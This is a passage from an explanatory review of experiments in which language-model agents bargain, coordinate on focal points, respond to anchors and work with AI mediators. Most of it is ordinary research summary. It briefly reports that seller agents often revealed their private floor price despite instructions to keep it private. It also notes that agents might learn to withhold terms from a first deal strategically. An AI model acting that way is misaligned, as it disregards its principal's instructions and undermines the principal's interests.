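| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Similarity explains much of the agreement, since copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to match. But the models also adjusted to the task. They chose 1 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 78.8% of the time when they had to match. The prompts for matching and differing also included an instruction to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the free-choice prompt, agreement fell to 45% for copies and 26% for different models, so deliberate matching may account for more of the agreement than it appears to in the table.

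Different models still matched more often than people did, which is encouraging for agents from different companies. But these questions tend to have one answer that most models default to. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game with two such answers. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 to let Bob see the animal.

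Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, reasoned that "on" naturally meant cat because cat was the first option. GPT-5.2, as Bob, thought an active signal just as naturally meant dog. Both treated an arbitrary convention as obvious, and the pair lost. Paying 5 to reveal the animal would have guaranteed them a profit. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy didn't fix this. GPT-5.2 had paid to reveal the animal in about 75% of cases, but when told its partner was a copy, it paid in only about 5% and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw.

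Models also differ in which kind of cue they follow when cues conflict. Hayler and colleagues offered a choice between a lever that paid slightly more than the others and a lever with a big red arrow. When models wrote strategies as computer programs, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Bargaining agents could diverge in the same way when the possible deals include both an equal split and a more efficient one.

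### When the obvious split is wasteful

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed a task in which the most obvious division is a poor one. Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second values A at 1 and B at 2.

| Division | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each agent | 150 | 150 | 300 |
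| All of A to the first, all of B to the second | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The second division is as equal as the first and gives each agent 50 more, so fairness and efficiency don't conflict here. Its total, Nash product and smallest individual gain are all higher. The even split's only advantage is that it is easy to see, and it wastes a quarter of the possible value. To find the better deal, the agents have to learn that they want different things.

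Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small Llama models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, with 30 trials per condition. In the first condition, the agents chatted freely and looked for a division that both found acceptable. In the second, they had to follow a protocol with set turns and separate message types for offers, acceptances and exits. Each offer had to state a share of every good. The third condition added a program that sent back messages that broke the rules and flagged any offer that was worse for the sender than its previous one.

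| Model and condition | Talks that ended in a deal | Average share of the best total in those deals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free chat | 90% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, protocol | 100% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, protocol and checker | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, free chat | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, protocol | 100% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, protocol and checker | 100% | 82.8% |

The improvement in agreement is smaller than it looks. The researchers read the 8B model's three apparent failures in free chat and found that two were real agreements their software had missed, so the true agreement rate there is nearer 97%.

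The protocol helped Scout find better trades, perhaps because stating a share of each good draws attention to possible swaps. It had almost no effect on the smaller model's average deal. The checker made results more consistent for both models but didn't raise Scout's average. Even in the best condition, the agents left about a sixth of the value unclaimed.

Averages near 75% fit the idea that agents settle for an even split, but don't prove it, because the exact values varied between trials and one transcript ends with a 60:40 division. The rules governed how agents made offers rather than which division they noticed, and the researchers didn't try pointing out the better division.

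### Building a focal point on purpose

A designer who wants to engineer a focal point first has to choose a division worth reaching. In the two-good task, the designer would only need to know which good each agent prefers. In the earlier trade of X for Y, the three rules pick three different deals, so the designer would also have to choose a rule. Pointing the agents to one deal then favours one side, even if the signal looks neutral.

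The designer then has to make the division stand out to every agent in the same way. An arrow, a position on a list or alphabetical order may not be enough, because different models respond to different cues. Alphabetical order can also change with the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German. It would be safer to name the division outright in both agents' prompts and tell each agent that the other has the same text.

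Hayler and colleagues tested parts of this with agents that share a goal. They gave all agents a written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions. The agents then consistently paid for the safe option in the cat-and-dog game. The rule reduced failures in six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2, but it also made agents too cautious in tasks where they could have worked out a convention together.

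Agents must also know which share is theirs, which is difficult for identical copies. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model collect objects without communicating. Some objects needed one agent and others needed the whole team. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower was not enough to stop them from reaching for the same object. The researchers then told each agent to infer from the scene how the team should divide the work, and to use its role to find its own part. This raised success to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when agents tried to predict each other's moves.

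With people, a designer can also rely on law or habit. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* describes an experiment in which a default rule became a focal point for people negotiating a contract. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) trained groups to use different bargaining solutions, then observed them over many more games. Isoni and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an induced solution can last. A language model agent with no memory of earlier negotiations would need the precedent in its prompt.

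None of these model experiments marks one division for two agents with opposed interests and then checks whether the agent that gets less accepts it. In that situation, ten cents was enough to make people ignore a label. A fair test would also need to mark a division that favours the other side, because an agent that follows a cue only when it benefits is still just bargaining for more.

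## Do anchors and reference points change the final deal?

In the sale with limits of 40 and 100, suppose the seller opens by asking for 95. The item is still worth 100 to the buyer, so the opening price alone is no reason to pay more. Now suppose another seller offers the buyer the same item for 80. The buyer should refuse to pay the first seller more than 80, so the price ought to fall.

The 95 is an anchor, a number seen early that biases an agent's judgement and pulls later offers towards it. The 80 changes the buyer's reference point, the outcome against which a party measures gains and losses. Unlike a focal point, neither has to make both sides expect the same deal.

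### How each one works

Nash's solution shows how far a better fallback should move a deal. Suppose two parties divide 100 and receive $d_1$ and $d_2$ if they fail to agree. If party 1 gets $x$, the Nash product is $(x - d_1)(100 - x - d_2)$. This is highest when the two gains are equal, which gives

$$x = \frac{100 + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

With no fallbacks, each party gets 50. If party 1 could get 20 elsewhere and party 2 nothing, party 1 gets 60 and party 2 gets 40, so each gains 40 over its fallback. Each extra unit of fallback therefore raises a party's share of the deal by half a unit.

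*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) notes that when price is the only issue, Nash's solution is the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits. The rival offer lowers the buyer's limit to 80, so the midpoint falls from 70 to 60.

The asking price of 95 appears nowhere in this calculation. To represent the effect of such a number, Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, treat an anchored agent as if it paid a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The agent chooses the deal $a$ that maximises

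$$U(a) - \gamma \, d(a, a_0)$$

Here $U(a)$ is the deal's value to the agent, $a_0$ is the first proposal, $d$ is the distance between the two deals and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. Suppose an agent would otherwise aim for a price of 70, but the first proposal was 90. If the agent gives the squared distance from 90 a quarter as much weight as the squared distance from 70, it will aim for 74.

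Real opening offers are harder to classify. A seller with high costs will usually ask for more, so a buyer who raises its estimate after a high opening may be reasoning well. People can also adopt an opening price of 95 as a reference point and count 80 as a saving of 15. Bergemann and colleagues describe Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler's 2001 work on human negotiators as showing that the opening offer shifts the other side's reference point and predicts the final price.

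### Sellers that open high

The best way to detect an anchor is to change the opening offer and see whether the final price changes with it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over 161 products from online classified adverts. Each agent knew its own target price but had no stated limit. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target, without specifying a number. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

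The table converts their results to a scale on which 0% is the buyer's target price and 100% is the seller's. The first four models bargained with copies of themselves. The other two, o1 and QwQ, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. o1 bargained with GPT-4o sellers, and QwQ with Qwen2.5 sellers.

| Buyer | Ordinary opening | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
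| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |
| o1 | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| QwQ | 50% | 67% | 49% |

The high opening raised the price by 26 to 44 points when both agents used the same model. The warning removed about half of the increase for Qwen2.5 but only about a sixth for GPT-4o.

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less susceptible to anchoring, but the results for o1 support this only when the buyer had a warning. Without one, a high opening raised o1's price by 28 points, slightly more than it raised GPT-4o's. The warning halved o1's increase and eliminated QwQ's. Even without a warning, QwQ was less susceptible than Qwen2.5, the model Alibaba developed it from. The buyer's personality, which the researchers varied at random, made no significant difference.

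Anchoring may not account for the whole price increase. An instruction to open high could make a seller push for a higher price throughout the talks, and a buyer with no stated limit could reasonably treat a high asking price as evidence of the product's value.

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, came closer to changing only the number. They had three Gemini models buy a camera from a seller that opened at either $520 or $550. In a third version, the buyer made the first offer. These are the average final prices:

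| Buyer | Seller opens at $520 | Seller opens at $550 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $432 | $445 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $455 | $470 | $435 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $476 | $481 | $486 |

Adding $30 to the opening price raised the final price by about $12 for 1.5 Pro, $15 for 1.0 Pro and $5 for Flash. These changes are between a sixth and a half of the $30 increase. The averages come without margins of error, and Flash's change is small enough that it could be due to chance.

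Opening first helped two of the buyers but not Flash. An agent that opens with a poor offer may anchor the talks against itself. Some agents also don't stick to their own offers. In one negotiation, a GPT-4o mini buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, then went back to $480 and agreed.

### When the first offer predicts the last

Other studies let the agents choose the opening offer and test whether it predicts the final deal. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Ríos, Manrique and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against a copy of itself. The seller always made the first offer. Its cost was a random number between 20 and 40, and the buyer's value was between 60 and 80.

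Ríos and colleagues expressed each price as a position between the seller's cost (zero) and the buyer's value (one). The rank correlation between the opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. A correlation of one would mean that games with higher openings always had higher final prices. The link remained strong when they changed the randomness of the models' answers.

However, this measure can show a link where none exists. Suppose the seller always opens at 50 and the agents always settle at 45. With limits of 20 and 60, those prices have positions of 0.75 and 0.625. With limits of 40 and 80, the positions are 0.25 and 0.125. Both positions fall even though neither price has changed. The sellers' openings did cluster on 50 and other multiples of five, whatever their costs, so the correlations probably overstate the first offer's influence.

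Opening offers can also predict final deals because they carry information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer and a seller negotiated the number of units and the total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

When buyers opened, the correlation between the opening and final quantities was 0.911. But buyers with high demand opened at 78 units on average and those with low demand at 42, and the two groups had good reason to end up with different quantities. Among buyers with the same demand, the correlation was only 0.349 for high demand and 0.310 for low. Most of the opening's apparent effect on the final quantity therefore came from the opening revealing the buyer's demand.

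The link for payments weakened less within the two groups, falling from 0.862 overall to 0.687 and 0.628. This fits anchoring but doesn't prove it, because the figures combine nine models, and a model that bargains hard will tend to both open and finish with a low payment.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that is harder to explain by information alone. Agents using the open-weight model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale. In 123 deals for a saloon car, the final price closely followed the first price proposed but was only weakly related to how much either agent cared about price. If opening offers mattered mainly because they revealed the agents' priorities, the final price should have followed those priorities too.

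Cosentino and colleagues also made agents write a trade plan before each offer, stating what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient. Among agents that knew the other side's preferences, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The researchers didn't measure whether the plans reduced the influence of the opening price.

Stronger models don't clearly escape the effect. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* asked five models a pricing question that included either a low or a high number, 20 times each. On its index of anchoring, GPT-4o scored 13% and GPT-4.5 scored 6%. The other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same answer every time. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro had the stronger link between first and last offers in Ríos and colleagues' games. Even allowing for the problem with that measure, how well a model resists a number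 in a single question is a poor guide to how it will bargain, because in bargaining it also has to persuade an opponent to move away from the number.

More reasoning may not help either. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with 240 negotiations at each level. Higher effort shortened the talks from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 but didn't significantly change how the agents split the gains. This suggests that extra reasoning has a limited effect on the deal, though the experiment didn't test anchoring directly.

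### Do agents use a better fallback?

Agents should respond when their fallback changes, but some hardly do. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this with the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Both knew the asking price was $240,000. Four small OpenAI models each bargained with a copy of itself 100 times, and the researchers compared them with people from an earlier experiment.

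Shah and colleagues report that human negotiators anchored close to the midpoint of $230,000, which was also their median price. Buyers using any of the four models anchored at the seller's floor of $225,000. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini settled at that floor, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1 nano at $228,500. Sellers using three of the models often revealed their floor early, despite instructions to keep it private.

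These "anchors" are not simply first offers. Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each negotiator's offers:

$$y = d + b \tanh(ax - c)$$

Here $y$ is the offer at turn $x$, and the anchor $d$ is the level around which the offers move. The human buyers' anchor was $230,500 and the human sellers' was $229,500. If those were opening offers, the buyers would have started by offering more than the sellers were asking, so the figures are better evidence of where each side's offers were centred than of where they started.

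Shah and colleagues then changed how good each side's alternative was and how much time pressure it faced. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also had details of the house and its neighbours:

| Scenario | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
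| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, but it got the same price with three models and $8,700 less with o4-mini. When the buyer's strength changed, the price moved in the expected direction only with GPT-4.1 mini.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the fallback, because each scenario also changed the time pressure. According to the paper's key, the side with the strong fallback was under high time pressure, which could cancel out its advantage. The experiment also used small models.

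Liang and Xu found that agents can respond to bargaining strength when the prompt builds it into their payoffs. They told each agent what fraction of its profit it would keep if talks went another round, from 0.4 for an impatient agent to 0.9 for a patient one. A patient party resembles one with a good fallback, because it loses less by refusing an offer. These fractions accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split. A principal might therefore do better to give the agent a new reservation price based on an outside offer than to mention the offer and hope the agent uses it.

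### Counting a discount as a gain

A high opening can also worsen a buyer's deal without lowering the buyer's rating of it. Takenami and colleagues had their agents rate each negotiation on a seven-point scale. High openings cost GPT-4o buyers a lot of money, but their average ratings rose slightly, from 4.96 to 5.00 for the outcome and from 5.30 to 5.42 for the process.

The researchers suggest that these buyers were pleased to have talked the seller down from a high price, which would make the opening price a reference point. But one of their examples doesn't fit this explanation. In talks over a flat, an ordinary seller asked for $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while a seller told to open high asked for $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The second buyer got a smaller discount, $300 instead of $400, yet rated the process and the relationship higher. A model's questionnaire answers may also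 have little to do with how it bargains.

The same reference point can enter a score on purpose. Oh and colleagues rate buyers with MERIT, which combines the buyer's gain, the discount from the opening price and how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. The discount part is

$$\frac{\text{opening price} - \text{final price}}{\text{opening price} - \text{seller's cost}}$$

Suppose the seller's cost is $400 and the final price is $450. This part of the score is 58% if the seller opened at $520 and 67% if it opened at $550, although the buyer pays the same amount. A seller can therefore raise the buyer's score by inflating the opening price.

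Oh and colleagues chose the score's weights, including the weight on the discount, to match the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. The combined score predicted those judgements better than profit did. But they also use the score as feedback to improve agents, and a principal who only wants to pay less should be wary of an agent trained to value discounts from a price that the other side chose.

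### Setting both sides' opening proposals

A designer can also choose every agent's opening numbers. Chergui and colleagues did this in a simulated mobile network where two agents share 60 megahertz of radio bandwidth and 40 gigahertz of computing capacity. One agent represents a broadband service with a delay limit of 50 milliseconds, and the other represents a critical service with a limit of 10 milliseconds. Both use a language model with one billion parameters, small enough to run locally and answer in about a second.

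Each negotiation follows these steps:

1. A simulator estimates the least bandwidth and computing capacity that each service needs. It judges delay by the average of the worst cases, meaning the worst 5% for broadband and the worst 0.001% for the critical service.
2. Each agent makes an opening proposal. With a fixed anchor, the model follows a cautious rule from its memory and asks for roughly the estimated amount. With a random anchor, a program draws a number and instructs the model to propose it.
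3. The simulator predicts the delay and energy use. The agents have a deal if their requests fit within the available capacity and both outcomes score well enough.
4. Otherwise, an agent asks for more if its delay is too long and gives way if the combined requests are too large. In other cases it tries to save energy.
5. The agents repeat the last two steps for up to five rounds. If they still haven't agreed, the system uses the last allocation that fits.

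With fixed anchors, the agents tended to stay near their cautious opening and reserve more capacity than they needed. Chergui and colleagues tried to prevent this by drawing the openings from a truncated Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve cut off at both ends. Between its lowest value $\alpha$ and highest value $\beta$, the probability density is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{x-\alpha}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1} e^{-\left(\frac{x-\alpha}{\lambda}\right)^k}, \qquad \lambda = (m-\alpha)\left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^{1/k}$$

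Here $m$ is the most likely value and $k$ controls the shape. A larger $k$ keeps the openings closer together, which suits the critical service because it has less room for error. If the simulator calculates that a service needs 20 megahertz before any safety margin, the settings are:

| Service | Lowest opening | Most likely | Highest opening | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 12 | 18 | 22 | 2 |
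| Critical | 17 | 19.6 | 22 | 5 |

In 200 trials, the random anchors raised energy savings to as much as 25%, measured against running at maximum power. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier overview by the same group, reports a median saving of about 17.5% with random anchors and a maximum of about 12% with fixed ones. The agents saved energy by letting the broadband service's delay rise from around 10 milliseconds to as much as 25, still well within its limit.

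It is less clear that randomness caused the savings. By the formula above, about four in five random openings are below the calculated need, whereas the fixed openings include a safety margin. The experiment therefore compares high fixed anchors with mostly low random ones. Fixed openings of 18 megahertz for broadband and 19.6 megahertz for the critical service might have saved just as much.

Chergui and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to open low. If the opening requests together exceed the capacity, the agents have to make forced cuts, which can break a delay limit. In that case, the theory puts an upper bound on the loss from anchoring of

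$$\frac{1.2}{1 + 0.03\,D}$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between the opening and the allocation the agent needs. The bound falls from 1.2 when $D$ is zero to 0.3 when $D$ is 100, because an agent that opens well below its need leaves room for the cuts. When the opening requests do fit, the bound is $0.05D$ instead, so a distant opening can do more harm. Neither result requires a random opening.

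Opening low is also easier when both agents serve one network operator, because the operator's energy bill falls whichever agent gives up capacity. If the agents had separate principals, an agent that opened low would risk losing capacity it later needed.

### Would a fair number work better?

Nobody appears to have tested whether two language model agents reach a different deal when they are given a fair anchor before talks than when one party chooses the anchor. The closest experiments cover only parts of this question.

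Past allocations are one possible source of a neutral number. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues had agents for the same two kinds of service start from allocations stored in a shared memory. The experiment compared agents that judged delay by its average with agents that judged it by the worst cases. Those using the average broke the critical service's limit in 11 of 200 trials, while those using the worst cases never did but saved less energy. A past allocation can therefore be a dangerous starting point if the agents don't check it properly. However, the experiment doesn't show what the past allocations contributed, because all the agents started from them.

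This experiment also gives little evidence about whether a language model would stick to a past allocation, because the model only outputs a target. An ordinary program then adjusts the bandwidth and computing capacity to meet the limits.

Liang and Xu's study provides a more useful comparison, although it wasn't designed to. Sellers didn't know the buyer's demand, so when they opened, they proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the expected demand of 60. The final quantities moved in different directions depending on the buyer's actual demand, and the correlation between opening and final quantities was only 0.164. These negotiations secured 96.1% of the available gains, compared with 94.8% when the buyer opened. The agents were able to move away from a middling opening when one side knew that a different quantity would be better.

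The final payment tracked the seller's opening offer more closely than the final quantity did. The correlation between the opening and final payments was 0.725 among buyers with high demand and 0.478 among those with low demand. Both sides can gain from correcting a poor quantity, but whichever side benefits from the first payment has a reason to defend it.

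## What does a mediator that only proposes deals achieve?

A proposing mediator is a third party, often another language model, that learns what each side wants and suggests a complete deal, whereas anchors and reference points leave the agents to find one themselves. The deal takes effect only if every party accepts it, so each party still makes its own decision, which it would not do if the mediator chose for it.

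### How the procedure works

The details vary, but the full procedure has five steps:

1. Each party privately tells the mediator what it wants, such as its reservation price or how much it values each good.
2. The mediator looks for a deal that scores well on its own objective, such as total gains, and that every party should prefer to the fallback.
3. It shows all the parties the same proposal.
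4. Each party accepts or rejects the proposal without knowing what the others chose.
5. If everyone accepts, the proposal takes effect. If anyone refuses, the parties get the fallback, which may be no deal, more talks or a deal they have already made.

The fallback determines what the mediator can achieve. In the earlier trade of X for Y, both agents gain nothing without a deal. A mediator that maximises total gains can therefore propose the four-for-four swap, which gives A 320 and B 80, and both should accept. But suppose the agents have already agreed to trade four X for two Y, which gives A 140 and B 160. B would then lose 80 by switching to the four-for-four swap and should refuse it. No other whole-unit trade would be acceptable to both agents either, because the existing deal is Pareto-efficient.

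If the agents had instead agreed to swap two X for two Y, with gains of 160 for A and 40 for B, both would do better with either the four-for-four swap or a trade of four X for three Y, which gives A 230 and B 120. The mediator could propose either deal, and both agents should accept it. Acceptance shows that the parties prefer a proposal to their fallback, but not that the mediator chose the fairest deal available.

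### A mediator told to maximise total gains

Erdogan and colleagues tested such a mediator in 30 of their two-good markets. In each of these, B has more room to extract gains from A. In the direct version, two copies of a model bargained as before, each seeking its own gain. In the mediated version, a third copy had instructions to maximise the two agents' total gains. It proposed a trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it.

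When exact values were known, the mediator came close to the highest possible total. All four models did worse in direct talks with exact values than when they knew only which good the other preferred. At the two lower levels of information, direct talks did better than the mediator. The agents could learn from each other's offers and replies, while the mediator had only the information it started with.

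Erdogan and colleagues caution that the two versions differ in several ways. The mediator had a different objective, prompt and way of communicating from the bargaining agents, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from giving the exact values to a third party. Two bargaining agents told to maximise their total gains might have done just as well without a mediator.

The mediator's task was also easy, because the total in these markets is always highest when agents hand over everything they have plenty of. A mediator that knew only which good each agent preferred could have found that trade, so its weaker results at the middle level may be due to poor reasoning as much as missing information. The ten-good markets, where that rule fails, would be a harder test.

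The experimenters also gave the mediator the agents' true values, so the agents did not have to reveal them. The experiment tested whether a model could use those values to propose a trade that both sides would accept.

### Improving a deal that people have already made

A mediator may get information more easily once the parties have a deal to fall back on. In 1985, the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed that a neutral expert could look for improvements after two parties had settled. The parties would keep their original deal unless both preferred the new one. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this idea in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, using a language model as the expert.

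Participants negotiated online in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller played a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer played a small-business owner. Each could earn up to $3 on top of a $3 fee if the final agreement was good for them. In half of the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, once the pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in private for three minutes. It had read their negotiation but not their confidential instructions, so it learned about their circumstances only from what they chose to reveal. It then drafted a replacement agreement, which each person could accept or reject.

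Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs, only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in the mediated group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the other group, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). The mediated group also rated the agreement as fairer, but no clearer or easier to carry out.

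The mediator's proposals kept the original price in 73 of 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. They added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Every proposal included terms besides price, compared with 16% of the first agreements in this group.

The acceptance rate is high compared with earlier attempts with people. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 system that calculated improvements from preferences the parties had stated before negotiating. Of the 14 pairs that reached this stage with an inefficient agreement, only three improved it. In a 2016 study of a similar system, 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements improved them. Those systems relied on preferences that might have changed during the talks, and the parties had to negotiate again to get the improvement. The language model asked about current preferences and wrote the new agreement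 itself.

The value of the new terms is less clear. People without a mediator had no comparable conversation after their deal, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing that the system looked for "win-win" improvements. Yang and Nyarko measured participants' opinions and had no independent score for each agreement. They read the high acceptance rate as a sign that the model routinely found deals that helped at least one side without hurting the other. The fact that participants accepted with money at stake supports this, but people may also accept a harmless clause about payment dates without gaining much from it.

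Some of these results would not carry over to agents. Satisfaction matters when people have to live with an agreement, but a model's rating of its own deal may have little to do with what its principal gets. People can also discover what they want during an interview, while an agent can pass on only what its principal has told it or what it can infer. Some agents also accept poor offers too readily, so an 87% acceptance rate among agents would be weaker evidence that their principals were better off.

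The search for missing terms is more likely to carry over. The agents in the AgenticPay tasks described earlier left much of the possible gain unclaimed, so a mediator that asked both sides about delivery dates or lease lengths would have plenty of room to improve their deals. The agents could also reject a bad proposal and keep their original agreement, provided they could tell the proposal was bad.

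### Mediators that join the talks

A mediator can also make suggestions while the parties are still talking. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people each play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played an unhappy buyer. The buyer and seller argued over a refund, apologies and the negative reviews they had posted about each other. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

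The dispute ended without a deal in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could be due to chance. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different issues, they also seemed to earn more points together with the AI than with a human mediator, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hale and Gratch didn't compare these points with those earned without a mediator, so they don't show that the AI was better than having none.

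The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI spoke. This is less obviously useful for agents, although hostile messages did seem to disrupt models' bargaining in TERMS-Bench. It is more relevant that almost half of the disputes here still failed, whereas knowing both sides' preferences was enough for a nearly ideal trade in Erdogan and colleagues' markets.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the people with simulated ones, all played by Claude Sonnet 4. They negotiated six cases from Harvard teaching materials, each with several parties and topics. A GPT-4.1 mediator followed the conversation and decided when to speak. One version of the mediator used simple prompts. The other looked for misunderstandings, bad feeling, faulty reasoning and poor communication, then drafted three possible responses and chose the best.

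GPT-4.1 also scored how far the parties agreed on each topic. The table shows how much agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten, in percentage points. Each figure averages 30 conversations.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | More elaborate mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
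| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The elaborate mediator helped most, in relative terms, when the parties competed. When they avoided conflict, using either mediator did worse than having no mediator. One possible reason is that a mediator brings up disagreements that the parties would otherwise leave alone, which lowers the score for a while even if it leads to a better deal later. Liu and colleagues saw this happen in some conversations.

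The score measures how much the parties seemed to agree, which is weak evidence of what they gained. People shown pairs of conversation excerpts agreed only moderately with GPT-4.1 about which had more consensus. GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of the mediator's messages, but those ratings had almost no correlation with whether agreement rose afterward, so they are poor evidence that a mediator is effective.

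*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates a simpler task, in which a group has to agree on a sentence about how to deal with global warming. Each simulated agent has an ideal sentence. A program converts sentences into lists of numbers to measure how close they are in meaning. In every round, the mediator picks two groups and asks GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combine their positions. It proposes the one closest to the average of the two positions, giving the larger group more weight. In the basic version, an agent moves to the new sentence if that sentence is closer to the agent's ideal than the status quo is. The process stops when more than half of the agents support one sentence.

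Reaching a majority took about five rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when the mediator asked for only one combined sentence and 42 when it proposed random sentences. Generating several compromises and checking them against the parties' preferences saved time. But a majority is much easier to get than unanimous acceptance, and it can leave a minority with a result it dislikes. In some versions, agents moved only to sentences they strictly preferred, and a group's members could leave only if enough of them approved. Some of those runs had no majority after 10,000 rounds.

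Briman and colleagues assume that the mediator knows every agent's ideal sentence. They leave agents that misreport their preferences to future work.

### Why would anyone tell the mediator the truth?

Suppose the mediator in the one-item sale asks for both reservation prices and proposes the midpoint. If the seller truthfully reports 40 and the buyer 100, the mediator proposes 70. If the seller reports 80 instead, the proposal rises to 90 and the seller's gain rises from 30 to 50. The buyer has the same reason to report a lower number. If the seller reports 80 and the buyer reports 60, the mediator concludes that no deal is possible, and they lose a joint gain of 60.

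Confidentiality doesn't solve this problem, because the seller's report still affects the price even if the buyer can't see it. Yang and Nyarko cite 2010 work by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay showing that a mediator doesn't in itself give rational parties a reason to be open.

Yang and Nyarko argue that waiting until after the deal helps. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline, and the seller may admit to wanting a quick sale too. They cite a procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred. Before the auction, when recommending that location could increase competition, 42% of bidders did so, compared with 94% of winners afterwards.

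This argument works best when the new terms help both sides and don't change the price. But if a quick transfer is worth 500 dollars to the buyer and costs the seller 100, the parties still have 400 dollars to divide, and the seller would have a reason to exaggerate the cost. Agents that expect mediation could also leave useful terms out of the first deal to bargain over them later. Yang and Nyarko's participants knew about the mediator in advance and showed no sign of doing this, but agents that handle thousands of similar deals would have more chances to learn the tactic.

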